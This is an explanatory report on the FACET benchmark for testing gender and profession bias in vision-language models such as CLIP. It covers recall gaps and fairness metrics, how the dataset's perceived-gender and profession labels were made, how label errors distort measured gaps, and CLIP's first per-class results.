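# Testing vision-language models for gender and profession bias with the FACET benchmark

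## How vision-language models are tested for unequal performance

A vision-language model is an AI model that learns from images and text together and can match the two or answer questions about a picture. People use these models to search their photo libraries, and blind people use them to find out what a photograph shows. Many of those photographs contain people, so researchers test whether the models work equally well for different groups.

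In one common test, researchers show a model photographs of nurses, guitarists or gardeners and count how often it recognises the profession when the person looks like a man and when the person looks like a woman. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of about 32,000 photographs for this kind of test, released by Meta. Annotators gave some 50,000 people in the photographs a label from a list of 52 classes, most of them occupations, and noted each person's perceived gender, age and skin tone. The people in the photographs did not state their own gender, so "men" and "women" in FACET results refer to how annotators judged their appearance.

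### Contrastive models

The experiments on FACET use two kinds of model. One kind, the contrastive model, scores how well a text fits an image but doesn't generate text. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers (a vector), and its text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is higher when they point in more similar directions.

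Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that came with it. Each training batch held 32,768 image-text pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity between the image and text vectors of the real pairs and lowers it for the more than one billion wrong pairings in the batch. CLIP therefore learns to associate the word "doctor" with whatever tends to appear in pictures that come with that word, including stethoscopes and, if most doctors in online pictures are men, looking like a man. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, note that among CLIP's text vectors "nurse" lies unusually close to "female" and "doctor" unusually close to "male".

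To classify a person's profession with CLIP, a researcher writes one sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a doctor" or "a photo of a nurse". The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, the image encoder does the same for the photograph, and the model chooses the class whose sentence is most similar to the photograph. This is called zero-shot classification because the model hasn't seen training examples labelled for the task. Radford and colleagues found that on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, CLIP matched an older classifier, ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled pictures that ResNet-50 had learned from.

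CLIP picks the label with the highest score, and the top scores can be close. Suppose a photograph of a doctor scores 0.27 for "doctor", 0.26 for "nurse" and 0.18 for "guitarist", so CLIP correctly picks "doctor". If the same scene with a woman in it scored 0.01 lower for "doctor" and 0.01 higher for "nurse", CLIP would wrongly pick "nurse". The procedure also doesn't let CLIP abstain, so it must always pick a label from the list.

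Queryable, an iPhone app, puts the same method to everyday use by searching the owner's photo album with CLIP. The app encodes every photograph once and stores the vectors. It then encodes each search phrase as the user types it, ranks the photographs by similarity and returns the top few. Its developer, mazzzystar (2022), writes in *Run CLIP on iPhone to Search Photos* that this makes real-time search possible across tens of thousands of photographs. A user might type "doctor" to find pictures from a hospital colleague's leaving party. If photographs of women score slightly lower for that word, they move down the ranking, and those below the cut-off do not appear.

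### Generative models

A generative model, such as LLaVA or OpenAI's GPT-4o, answers in words. In a typical open model like LLaVA, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a connecting layer passes them to a language model, which uses them and the user's question to generate an answer piece by piece. The model doesn't need a list of labels, but researchers usually supply one because free-form answers are hard to score.

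Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Large Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Demographic Attributes and Prompts*, asked generative models two kinds of question about FACET photographs. For one, the model gives a one-word label from the list of 52 classes, which is close to what CLIP does. For the other, it answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether the image shows, say, a nurse. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes gender in the question: "Is there a {gender} {occupation} in the photo?" With this wording, a wrong "no" to a question about a female doctor could mean that the model missed the profession or misjudged the gender.

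Blind people are among those with the most to lose from errors by these models. Be My AI, a phone app built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, describes photographs aloud and answers follow-up questions. A blind patient might send it the staff picture from a clinic's website and ask which of the people are doctors. If the model recognises male doctors more reliably, the answer leaves out some of the women, and the patient has no easy way to notice. Users are interested in such details. In research that Microsoft described, one blind or low-vision participant said they wanted to know the gender and race of board members pictured on an employer's website.

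Vision-language models sometimes make mistakes about people in everyday use. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, interviewed 14 visually impaired users of Be My AI, and three reported mistakes about gender. In one case, the app took a hidden ponytail for short hair. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, had 20 blind and low-vision people use a similar app, running on GPT-4o, for two weeks. It answered 22.2% of their questions incorrectly, yet they rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. Neither study compared how well its app recognised the professions of men and women, which would require many photographs with known labels.

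### Recall and the recall gap

The basic measure in FACET experiments is recall: the share of people who carry a given label to whom the model gives that label. Researchers compute it separately for men and for women and subtract:

recall gap = recall for men − recall for women

In an invented set of 100 men and 100 women, all labelled "doctor", a model recognises 70 of the men and 55 of the women as doctors. Its recall is 70% for men and 55% for women, so the recall gap is 15 percentage points. The gap is positive when the model does better on men and negative when it does better on women.

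The uncertainty in the 15-point gap depends on how many people are in each group. A different 100 men and 100 women would give a somewhat different gap, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points. With only 50 people in each group, the interval would include zero. Some researchers therefore test each class for statistical significance. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) reports significant gender differences in CLIP's answers for 19 of 42 FACET classes.

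Gustafson and colleagues compute the gap separately for each class because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. A model with a gap of 15 points for doctors and −15 for nurses would average zero and look fair. Lian and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute values of the gaps. Even this average can hide a large gap for one profession. For a large version of CLIP on FACET, they found an average gap of 8.9 points across the classes and a largest gap of 49.8.

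### Equality of opportunity and equalized odds

Recall for a label such as "doctor" is measured only on people who are doctors. The true negative rate is measured on everyone else, as the share to whom the model does not give that label. If a model labels 10 out of 100 nurses as doctors, its true negative rate for "doctor" on that set is 90%.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines two kinds of fairness that can be expressed with these two rates. Equality of opportunity requires equal recall in both groups, which is the same as a recall gap of zero for that class. In lending, the paper's motivating case, this means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. Equalized odds also requires equal true negative rates, so that people who would default have the same chance of being refused.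 Hardt and colleagues state this second condition in terms of false positive rates, which is equivalent because a group's true negative and false positive rates add up to 100%.

The model that recognised 70 men and 55 women fails equality of opportunity, and therefore also fails equalized odds. But a model can satisfy equality of opportunity and still fail equalized odds, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out. Suppose an engineer adjusts the model until it recognises 70 of the 100 female doctors too. The recall gap is now zero, so the model satisfies equality of opportunity. Suppose the test set then gains 100 male and 100 female nurses, and the model labels 30 of the men and 10 of the women as doctors. Its true negative rate for "doctor" is 70% for men and 90% for women, so it fails equalized odds by 20 points.

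Gustafson and colleagues found that CLIP's largest difference in true negative rates was for retailers, 3.8 points higher for men, which suggests that it labels too many women as retailers. For tennis players the difference was −3.0, which suggests that it labels too many men as tennis players. They nonetheless chose recall as FACET's main measure because many vision tasks involve several people in one picture, or a model that detects a person where there is none, and it is unclear which gender a false detection should count towards. This problem mostly disappears when each photograph shows one person, so using recall for classification leaves out some information that researchers could have had.

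A model can satisfy even equalized odds and still be bad. If it always answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows a doctor, it has a recall of 100% and a true negative rate of 0% for both groups, so it passes. Both definitions use only the true label, the group and the model's answer, and Hardt and colleagues prove that no measure of this type can distinguish certain situations in which different causes produce the same numbers. The 15-point gap might come from an association between doctors and men inside the model, or from fewer of the women in the set wearing a stethoscope.

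### Three meanings of "bias"

So far, "bias" has meant that a model recognises a profession less reliably in one group than in another. Papers on vision-language models also use the word for at least two other things, and researchers have used FACET to study all three.

Another test checks whether a model's search results include men and women equally often for a phrase that mentions no gender. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) ran searches such as "A photo of a doctor" over FACET and other image sets. They scored the results with MaxSkew, which measures how far the gender mix of the top results departs from an equal split. A model with no recall gap can still give unbalanced search results. Classification only requires "doctor" to score higher than the other labels for a given photograph, whereas search ranks many photographs by their scores for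 one sentence, so the size of each score matters. A model could classify every doctor correctly but score the men slightly higher throughout, which would fill the first page of results with men.

An equal split is also a debatable target. It resembles what Hardt and colleagues call demographic parity, the requirement that a decision be independent of group membership. They object that this requirement can rule out a perfectly accurate predictor. If a photo album contains 80 male doctors and 20 female ones, a search that returns every doctor and nobody else produces an 80:20 mix. Whether that counts as bias depends on what the search is for. *VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark, has separate scores for unequal accuracy in matching pronouns to people and for unequal search results. The direction and size of the bias it measured depended on both the task and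 the model.

In the remaining sense, unequal performance means that a model ascribes different traits or abilities to men and women when the photograph gives no grounds for doing so. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tested 22 generative models with questions about personality, skills and suitability for jobs, which they could answer with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The models ascribed negative traits such as "moody" and "arrogant" more often to men, and most of the skills more often to women. That study used other photographs, but Hirota and colleagues asked models similar questions about FACET images, such as whether the person could become a teacher. They scored the answers with YGap, the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women.

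Recall cannot be measured in such a test, because no answer about a stranger's arrogance is correct. The sensible reply is "unsure", but models rarely give it. Comparing groups cannot detect this problem, since a model that called every man and every woman arrogant would have a YGap of zero. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) asked eight models questions about faces in hiring, legal and medical settings. They concluded that the main failure was making inferences that the picture could not support, more than making them unequally. The worst model did so on 99% of the questions that could not be answered from the picture.

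## What the FACET dataset contains and how it was labelled

Every recall gap on FACET depends on two labels for each person, a profession and a gender. Annotators assigned both by looking at the photograph, so interpreting a gap requires knowing who the annotators were and what information they had.

### The 52 classes

Gustafson and colleagues took the classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English concepts in a tree from general to specific. They started with the concepts under "person" and removed those that earlier researchers had flagged as offensive, which left 1,239 candidates. They then kept only the concepts with at least 500 pictures in ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled images. A model trained on ImageNet-21k can therefore be tested on FACET without further training.

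The researchers also tried to keep the classes at a similar level of detail. ImageNet-21k contains both "doctor" and "surgeon", and a model that answers "doctor" for a surgeon is not really wrong. As a rough fix, they excluded classes more than five levels below "person" in the tree. They then chose mainly occupations, sports, arts and leisure activities from the remaining classes, and ended up with 52 classes.

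The FACET team considered choosing concepts that are easy to picture, but dropped the idea. "Mother", for example, is easy to picture, but a photograph of a woman with a child doesn't show whether she is the child's mother. The same doubt applies to some of the classes the team kept, including "doctor".

The final list of 52 classes includes nurses, carpenters and judges, but also backpackers, patients and people praying. Lian and colleagues nonetheless describe all of them as occupations. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* drops ten classes, including patient, student and backpacker, and uses the 25,416 images of the other 42. Two papers that report an average gap on FACET may therefore have averaged over different classes.

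Six of the class names end in "man": lawman, boatman, repairman, craftsman, fireman and horseman. A CLIP prompt built from one of these names, such as "a photo of a fireman", contains a gendered word. CLIP might score that prompt higher for men because of the word itself, in which case part of any gap in these classes would come from the label's wording.

Some FACET classes overlap in photographs. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that they do not, because no class lies beneath another in the WordNet tree. But "retailer" and "seller" are separate classes, and so are "carpenter" and "craftsman". A model that calls a carpenter a craftsman usually gets no credit, though most people would accept the answer.

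### Finding the photographs

The photographs come from Segment Anything 1 Billion, a collection Meta assembled to train models that outline objects in images. Meta licensed the images from a large photo company, according to its *FACET Dataset* (2023). Gustafson and colleagues drew their candidate photographs from about 6 million of these images.

They searched this pool by text, using a list of related words from WordNet for each class. For rare classes they added nouns such as "flute" for flutists. A program reduced each photograph's caption to base words, so that "The person is playing the flute" became "person", "play" and "flute". It then counted how many words from the caption and tags were on each list, and they sent the photographs with the most matches to the annotators.

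Some matches are wrong, since a caption can mention a doctor who isn't in the picture. Gustafson and colleagues therefore inspected 50 matching photographs per class and sent more candidates for classes where matches were often wrong. They wanted classes of roughly equal size, but the pool didn't contain enough matching photographs for many classes.

The FACET team deliberately used no image-recognition model to select photographs. A model that fails to recognise female carpenters would have kept them out of the test set, and testing on that set could not have revealed the problem. Selecting by caption can introduce its own bias, though. If caption writers tended to mention a man's profession but describe a woman in the same white coat as "a smiling woman", fewer female doctors would have reached the annotators.

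The annotators first quickly filtered the candidate photographs. They saw several at once, with a few likely classes, and noted how many people in each photograph matched. The default answer was zero. Photographs with more than five matching people were excluded because labelling them would have taken too long. This step removed about 80% of the candidates.

### Labelling each person

In the remaining photographs, annotators drew a box around every person who fitted any of the 52 classes. They gave each person a primary class and, where necessary, a secondary one, for example when a guitarist was also singing. The class sizes that Gustafson and colleagues list add up to 53,228, but the dataset contains 49,551 people, which suggests that about 7% of them have a secondary class.

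Annotators next judged each person's skin tone on the Monk Skin Tone Scale, which has ten shades from light to dark. Three annotators judged each person, because an annotator's own skin tone can influence how they see someone else's. Each picked at least two neighbouring shades, and the dataset contains all their choices. For one guitarist, they picked shades from 3 to 6, most often 5.

These three annotators also checked the class and box that had been assigned to the person earlier. If any of them objected to either, the research team deleted the annotation and sent the photograph back for new boxes.

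Annotators labelled gender in a separate task, along with age group, hair, headwear, lighting and similar attributes. For gender, they marked the person as having more stereotypically male attributes, more stereotypically female attributes or attributes outside the gender binary, or marked that they could not tell.

Apparently only one annotator judged each person's gender. Gustafson and colleagues write that they collected three annotations "for perceived skin tone only", and that they separated the skin tone and gender tasks for this reason. The data format is consistent with this, since the file contains the total of the three annotators' votes for each skin tone but only a yes or no for each gender option. Researchers can therefore see how much annotators disagreed about a person's skin tone, but not whether a second annotator would have judged the person's gender differently. This might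 matter when a person's gender is hard to judge from the image, as with a motorcyclist in a helmet.

### The annotators and their training

Gustafson and colleagues count 165 annotators who passed the training: 51 in the United States, 40 in the Philippines, 21 in Colombia, 20 in Kenya, 15 in Spain, 14 in Egypt and 4 in Taiwan. That makes seven countries, although the main text of their paper gives six. They had aimed for similar numbers in each region, but pass rates differed. They had no other demographic information about the annotators, so nobody can check whether the women and men among them judged the photographs differently.

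An outside vendor supplied the annotators, whose hourly wage depended on their country. Before each task, they practised on examples that the research team had already labelled, and only those who agreed with the team often enough went on to the real photographs. The team also reviewed annotators' work on the boxes by hand. The most common mistake was including an object, such as a guitar, in the box around the person.

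Gustafson and colleagues argue that this training also screened out biased annotators, because a consistent bias would have lowered their scores. The training could only catch biases that the research team did not share, since the team's judgments served as the correct answers. If the team and an annotator both took a short-haired woman in overalls for a man, the annotator would have passed.

### Who is in the dataset

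Annotators perceived about 33,000 of the people (67%) as men and about 10,000 (21%) as women. They placed 95 outside the gender binary and could not determine the gender of about 6,000 (11%).

The classes vary even more in size. The largest, lawman, has about 80 times as many people as the smallest, bartender. The table below shows ten of the 52 classes. Its last column is the total minus the men, women and non-binary people.

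| Class | Total | Men | Women | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawman | 4,609 | 3,768 | 403 | 435 |
| Laborer | 3,030 | 2,208 | 378 | 443 |
| Singer | 1,518 | 1,013 | 428 | 63 |
| Dancer | 1,475 | 510 | 812 | 143 |
| Nurse | 1,124 | 322 | 535 | 264 |
| Doctor | 861 | 361 | 313 | 186 |
| Electrician | 505 | 415 | 7 | 83 |
| Hairdresser | 461 | 342 | 85 | 31 |
| Cheerleader | 410 | 78 | 314 | 18 |
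| Bartender | 57 | 37 | 14 | 6 |

Women outnumber men in only four classes: dancer, nurse, gymnast and cheerleader. The hairdressers are mostly men, even though Gustafson and colleagues mention hairdressing as a career people associate with women. FACET's proportions reflect which photographs a photo company had and how their captions described them, so they are weak evidence of who does these jobs.

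The surplus of men makes the recall figures for women less certain, but it doesn't in itself bias the recall gap, because researchers compute recall separately for each group. With seven female electricians, one different answer from the model changes recall for women by 14 percentage points. Gustafson and colleagues therefore compare two groups only if each has at least 50 people. Thirteen classes, including fireman, judge, soccer player and carpenter, have fewer than 50 women in the whole dataset.

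The groups are smaller still for classification, because Gustafson and colleagues use only photographs with one labelled person. They do this because a label for a whole photograph is ambiguous if the photograph shows both a doctor and a patient. The restriction leaves about 21,000 images, which contain fewer than half of the people in FACET.

The people of undetermined gender are also unevenly distributed across professions. They make up 4% of singers but 22% of doctors, 23% of nurses and 38% of astronauts, probably because masks, caps and helmets hide faces and hair. Many of the photographs date from the COVID-19 pandemic, and Gustafson and colleagues note that doctors and nurses in them wear far more protective equipment than in older pictures. A comparison of male and female doctors leaves out those whose gender the annotators couldn't tell, so it covers doctors whose faces are easier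 to see than average.

### Why the labels describe perceived gender

Gustafson and colleagues label "perceived gender presentation" because nobody can determine a person's gender from a picture alone, and trying to can harm people who are often misgendered.

For FACET's purpose, an annotator's impression has one advantage over self-report because it is based on what is visible in the image, which is all a vision-language model receives. A model that recognises fewer doctors among women must be responding to something visible. If strangers consistently see someone as a man, a model will probably respond to the same features, even if the person identifies differently.

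This argument covers claims about how models respond to appearance, but not claims about how well they serve women as a group, which includes women whom strangers take for men. FACET's women's group may even leave out some of the women for whom this matters most. The instructions mention "stereotypically" female attributes, so annotators could easily label a woman with cropped hair and a hard hat as a man or as undetermined. The remaining group would then look more conventionally feminine than women in general.

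Annotators did not label race. Gustafson and colleagues give three reasons: race is not a visually salient category, labelling it exacerbates bias, and misclassification can cause emotional distress. But they acknowledge similar problems with gender and address them by labelling only perceived gender. They could have treated race the same way, and older face datasets such as FairFace and UTK-Face include race labels. They also warn that skin tone is not a substitute for race. FACET can therefore show whether a model recognises doctors with darker skin less often, but not whether it recognises Black doctors less often.

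#### Objections and the authors' replies

Gustafson and colleagues accept that a short list of genders risks erasing people who don't fit it. They point out that adding categories would represent more people but leave fewer in each, making the statistics less reliable.

The numbers support them, but also show how little the extra category achieves. Annotators placed only 95 people outside the binary, and no class has more than 14 of them. That is too few to measure recall for a single profession, so experiments on individual professions leave these people out of the results. Researchers can use the category only by pooling all the classes, as Gustafson and colleagues do when they test whether a model can find a person in a photograph at all.

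Another objection is that strangers assigned the labels. Gustafson and colleagues reply that they trained the annotators thoroughly and avoided automatic methods, such as inferring gender from the pronouns in a caption. They also recruited annotators in several countries to get a wider range of views. Training reduces careless mistakes, but a range of views is of limited use when only one annotator judges each person's gender, because the label depends on which annotator got the photograph.

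Self-reported labels would avoid this problem, and Gustafson and colleagues agree that they are preferable. They say they needed outside annotators because they adapted an existing set of photographs. This doesn't answer the objection, since Meta could have paid for new photographs of people who describe themselves. In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recommend that anyone who builds such a test set plan for consent and diversity from the start, and argue that later fixes are a poor replacement.

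### The profession label is also a judgment from appearance

Annotators judged professions from the same photographs as gender, though critics of FACET-style datasets have mostly focused on gender. Judging from a photograph is unproblematic for classes such as guitarist, skateboarder or person using a computer, because the label only requires that the person is doing the activity. But whether someone is a doctor, a judge or a teacher depends on facts that a photograph doesn't show.

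Gustafson and colleagues give the example of a person in scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse. They let annotators record both classes, one as primary and one as secondary. In their own experiments, they accept either answer from the model.

FACET's data file stores each person's primary and secondary classes in separate columns, and only the primary column always has an entry. Researchers who use the file need to accept either class as correct. If they read only the primary column, a model that answers "nurse" for someone labelled "doctor" first and "nurse" second gets no credit. The order of the labels then affects the model's score, and a stereotype could influence that order. For example, an annotator might put "doctor" first for a man in scrubs and "nurse" first for a woman in the same clothes.

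The first filter also affects who counts as a doctor, because annotators were instructed to judge whether the image was "a good representation for the category". They would probably have labelled a surgeon in a suit at a lectern "speaker" rather than "doctor". Recall for "doctor" is therefore measured on people who look like doctors, and a model might do worse on doctors in ordinary photographs.

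This could distort the gap as well as the overall level. Suppose annotators accepted any man in a white coat as a doctor but wanted to see a stethoscope before accepting a woman. The women in the doctor class would then be easier to recognise than the men, so a model that is worse at recognising female doctors might look fair.

Gustafson and colleagues took some precautions against labels based on gender stereotypes. The guidelines showed at least one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female example of each class. The three annotators who judged skin tone could also object to the class, but they only had to say whether they agreed with a label that someone had already chosen. This procedure would catch a guitarist labelled as a drummer, but it is less likely to catch a female doctor labelled as a nurse, because that label looks plausible to anyone who assumes that women in medicine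 are nurses.

### How label errors change the recall gap

*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) warns that errors in the test labels make a fairness audit unreliable, and that researchers still don't understand well how much these errors affect the results. Such errors can be common. In a random sample of 1,000 items from a Google dataset of emotions in text, 30% were mislabelled.

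The error rate in FACET is harder to judge. Meta conceded in its announcement of the dataset that "the risk of mislabeling is real". Gustafson and colleagues completed a standard questionnaire that includes a question on whether they had analysed disagreement between annotators. In their answer, they described only the mistakes that people made in training.

An invented example shows how much labelling errors could matter. Suppose a model recognises 70% of male doctors and 55% of female doctors, so the true recall gap is 15 points. It also mistakes 10% of nurses for doctors, whatever their gender. The test set contains 100 men and 100 women labelled "doctor", but some are really nurses.

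| Nurses with the label "doctor" | Recall for men | Recall for women | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| 20 men and 20 women | 58% | 46% | 12 |
| 20 women | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| 20 men | 58% | 55% | 3 |

In the last row, for example, the men's group contains 80 doctors and 20 nurses. The model answers "doctor" for 56 of the doctors and 2 of the nurses, which makes 58 out of 100. It is right about the other 18 nurses, but the test counts these answers as mistakes.

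Errors that affect both groups equally make the gap somewhat smaller, but errors that depend on gender can distort it far more. If only the women's group contains nurses, the gap grows to 24 points. It nearly disappears if only the men's group does, and with 30 such men it would change sign. One would expect nurses only in the men's group if annotators assume that a man in scrubs is a doctor. The same 20 errors among the men would also make a fair model look biased, giving a model that recognised 70% of doctors in both groups a measured gap of −12 points.

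So far we have assumed, optimistically, that the model's mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes. CLIP learned from text that people wrote, and may have picked up the same stereotypes. Suppose the model recognises 55 of 100 women who are doctors, and annotators labelled 20 of the other 45 as nurses. Those 20 drop out of the doctor class, so measured recall for women rises from 55% to 55 out of 80, or about 69%. With recall for men still at 70%, the measured gap shrinks from 15 points to about 1. If the model also answered "nurse" for these 20 women, the test would count those answers as correct.

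Adding more annotators wouldn't necessarily solve this, since they might share the stereotype. The reliable remedy is to find out what the people in the photographs actually do, which is rarely possible with pictures from a photo company.

Mistakes about gender, by contrast, mix the two groups, which usually makes the measured gap smaller. They affect the women's result more because that group is smaller. If annotators mistook 3% of FACET's 33,000 men for women, about 1,000 men would end up in a group of roughly 10,000. In the example above, this would raise measured recall for women from 55% to 56.5%. The same error rate among women would move only about 300 people into the men's group, which would hardly change the men's result.

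The gaps measured with FACET may still be real despite possible label errors. Such errors are unlikely to explain a large gap for guitarists, because a guitar is usually easy to see. A gap of a few points for doctors or nurses is less certain, since a modest number of one-sided errors could produce it or hide a larger one.

### Licence and availability

Researchers may use FACET only to evaluate models, and only for non-commercial research on the fairness and robustness of vision models. They must accept Meta's licence terms, which prohibit training on the annotations, before they download the data. The ban helps keep the test meaningful, because a model trained on FACET's labels could score well on these photographs without having become fairer on others. Researchers who want to reduce a model's bias by training it on labelled examples must get those examples elsewhere.

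In March 2026, Lian and colleagues described FACET as publicly available, and *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* used it that September. Meta's online catalogue, *Datasets*, also lists it. Gustafson and colleagues planned no updates but promised to remove objectionable images that users report, so a recent download may contain slightly fewer photographs than the original 31,702.

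## The first FACET test of CLIP

Gustafson and colleagues published the first FACET results with the dataset in 2023. They tested for gender gaps in classification using ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP. The result is dated and is weak evidence about the models people use today. It is still the baseline for later experiments, which reuse the same photographs, and it is simple enough to check by hand.

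Gustafson and colleagues had CLIP choose one of the 52 classes for each of about 21,000 photographs with a single labelled person. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. Because they required at least 50 men and 50 women per class, they could compare men and women in at most 39 classes, and probably fewer. For example, FACET has 54 female repairmen, so the class is excluded if five of them share their photograph with another labelled person.

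### Results by class

The table shows the ten largest recall gaps in each direction, in percentage points, sorted by size. A negative gap means CLIP did better on women.

| Larger gaps | Recall gap | Smaller gaps | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer | −21.7 | Gymnast | −8.5 |
| Retailer | −17.0 | Waiter | 8.3 |
| Gardener | 16.4 | Painter | −6.1 |
| Reporter | −16.0 | Speaker | 5.4 |
| Craftsman | 13.6 | Hairdresser | −5.2 |
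| Nurse | −12.9 | Climber | −5.1 |
| Student | −12.8 | Horseman | −4.5 |
| Laborer | 10.3 | Guitarist | 4.0 |
| Skateboarder | 8.8 | Singer | 1.6 |
| Prayer | 8.8 | Lawman | 1.4 |

These figures are differences in recall and don't show the recall for each group. The paper's results by age give a rough idea of how high recall was. Among people who looked between 25 and 65, CLIP recognised 80.2% of guitarists, 52.7% of laborers and 28.5% of speakers. The 5.4-point gap for speakers is almost a fifth of CLIP's recall for that profession, while the 4.0-point gap for guitarists is only a twentieth.

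Any other class in the comparison must have a gap between −4.5 and 1.4 points, or it would be in the table. "Doctor" is almost certainly one of these classes, since FACET contains 361 male and 313 female doctors. This version of CLIP therefore recognised male and female doctors about equally often in these photographs, although doctors are the standard example of gender bias in this field. Labelling errors that affected one gender more than the other could still hide a gap.

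### Which gaps fit stereotypes

Gustafson and colleagues note that some of the gaps parallel stereotypes, such as those for nurses and hairdressers. The gaps for dancers and gymnasts also fit, as do the gaps in men's favor for laborers, craftsmen and skateboarders. But few people think of reporting as women's work, and CLIP's better recall for female climbers and horsemen goes against the stereotype, if anything. The gap for gardeners could be argued either way.

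It's safer to sort professions by stereotype before seeing the gaps, because it is easy to find a stereotype that fits a gap once its sign is known. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) did this for 15 occupations in a different experiment. It treats construction workers and firefighters as male-stereotyped, nurses and florists as female-stereotyped, and chefs and waiters as neutral. By this list, CLIP's gaps for nurses and laborers go in the expected direction, but the 8.3-point gap for waiters needs another explanation.

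One possible explanation is the label itself, because many English speakers call a woman in this job a waitress. Class names that end in "man" could have the same problem. Of these, craftsman has a large gap in favour of men, but lawman has a gap of only 1.4 points and horseman has one in favour of women. Boatman isn't in the table, although it has more than enough people of both genders. The ending "man" therefore doesn't seem to have a strong effect in general, though it might contribute to the gap for craftsman.

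Another possibility is that the same label covers different kinds of pictures for men and women. *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (Hall, Chern and colleagues, 2023) often found this for labels with large gaps in other image sets. "Base", for example, more often meant a baseball base in pictures of men and the bottom of an object in pictures of women. FACET's guidelines for the class "dancer" showed annotators both a ballerina and a break-dancer. If the women in this class mostly do ballet and the men mostly break-dance, the gap of 21.7 points might only mean that CLIP recognises ballet dancers more reliably than break-dancers.

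The test can't compare CLIP's performance on men and women in several of the most stereotyped jobs, because FACET has too few female firemen, carpenters, electricians and machinists. CLIP might fail badly on female carpenters, for example, but FACET has only seven of them.

### Why each class gets its own gap

The 20 gaps in the table average 9.4 points if we ignore their signs. With the signs included, positive and negative gaps cancel and the average is −1.6 points, which would suggest that CLIP treats men and women almost alike. Gustafson and colleagues reported each class separately because of this cancelling.

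They also didn't want the result to depend on which professions are common in each group. Suppose a model recognises 30% of speakers and 80% of guitarists, whatever their gender, and a test set contains 150 male speakers, 50 male guitarists, 50 female speakers and 150 female guitarists. The model is right about 42.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women, so it appears to be 25 points better on women even though there is no gender gap within either profession.

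Precision, the share of people given a label for whom it is correct, has a similar problem. Nurses make up about 5% of the women in FACET and 1% of the men. Suppose a model recognises 70% of nurses and mislabels 1% of everyone else as nurses, again regardless of gender. Its "nurse" label is then correct 79% of the time for women but only 41% of the time for men. Since the model's error rates are the same for both groups, this gap comes entirely from the different shares of nurses among the women and men in the dataset.

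Hall and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested the same version of CLIP on two other image sets. Using average precision, a measure that combines precision at many cut-offs, they found no significant overall difference between pictures of men and pictures of women. When they gave both groups the same ratio of pictures with and without each object, CLIP did significantly better on pictures of men. For earrings and helmets, the gap changed direction. They recommend either fixing this ratio or using recall together with the false positive rate, since neither measure depends on how common a label is.

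Plain accuracy would be even less useful here. Only about 1% of the people in FACET are gardeners, so a model that never answers "gardener" would be right about this label about 99% of the time.

The paper contains a slip about how to read the gap. Gustafson and colleagues define it as one group's recall minus the other's, but then write that a value above 1 means better performance for the first group and a value below 1 means better performance for the second. The threshold should be 0, since 1 would be correct only for a ratio. The next sentence gives 0 as the score of a perfectly fair model. The published conference version has the same wording. A reader who took 1 as parity would think that a model with a recall of 0.70 for men and 0.55 for women does better on women, because the difference of 0.15 is below 1.

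### What recall misses

CLIP's recall for retailers was 17.0 points higher for women than for men, apparently because it applied the label more freely to women. Its true negative rate was 3.8 points lower for women, so it also mistook a larger share of women who were not retailers for retailers.

The extra wrong answers outnumber the extra right ones because retailers are rare. About 23 of every 1,000 women in FACET are retailers. If the single-person photographs have a similar mix, the higher recall gives CLIP about 4 extra correct answers among these 23 women, and the lower true negative rate gives it about 37 extra wrong answers among the other 977. CLIP seems to lean towards "retailer" when a photograph shows a woman, so it would be misleading to say that it is good at recognising female retailers.

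The recall gap between men and women must be small for tennis players, since the class isn't among the 20 in the table. But recall doesn't count people wrongly labeled as tennis players. Out of 100 men who aren't playing tennis in their photograph, CLIP gives about three more that label than it does out of 100 such women.

Since CLIP must give everyone exactly one label, each woman it wrongly labels a retailer also counts as a miss for her true class. Part of the gap for gardeners or craftsmen might therefore come from CLIP's tendency to label women as retailers. Checking this would require knowing which wrong labels CLIP chose, and recall doesn't include that information. A female gardener labelled "farmer" lowers recall as much as one labelled "dancer", though the first mistake is much more forgivable.

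### Sampling error

The table of gaps has no margins of error, and some classes are small enough for chance to matter a great deal. If r is recall as a fraction and n is the number of people, the 95% margin of error on the gap is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √( r_men(1 − r_men)/n_men + r_women(1 − r_women)/n_women )

Gustafson and colleagues accept groups as small as 50. In a class with 200 men and 50 women, and a recall of about 50% for both, the men contribute 0.25/200 = 0.00125 to the sum and the women contribute 0.25/50 = 0.005. The square root of the total is 0.079, so the margin is about 15 points. A measured gap of 10 points could then reflect a true gap anywhere from roughly −5 to 25 points.

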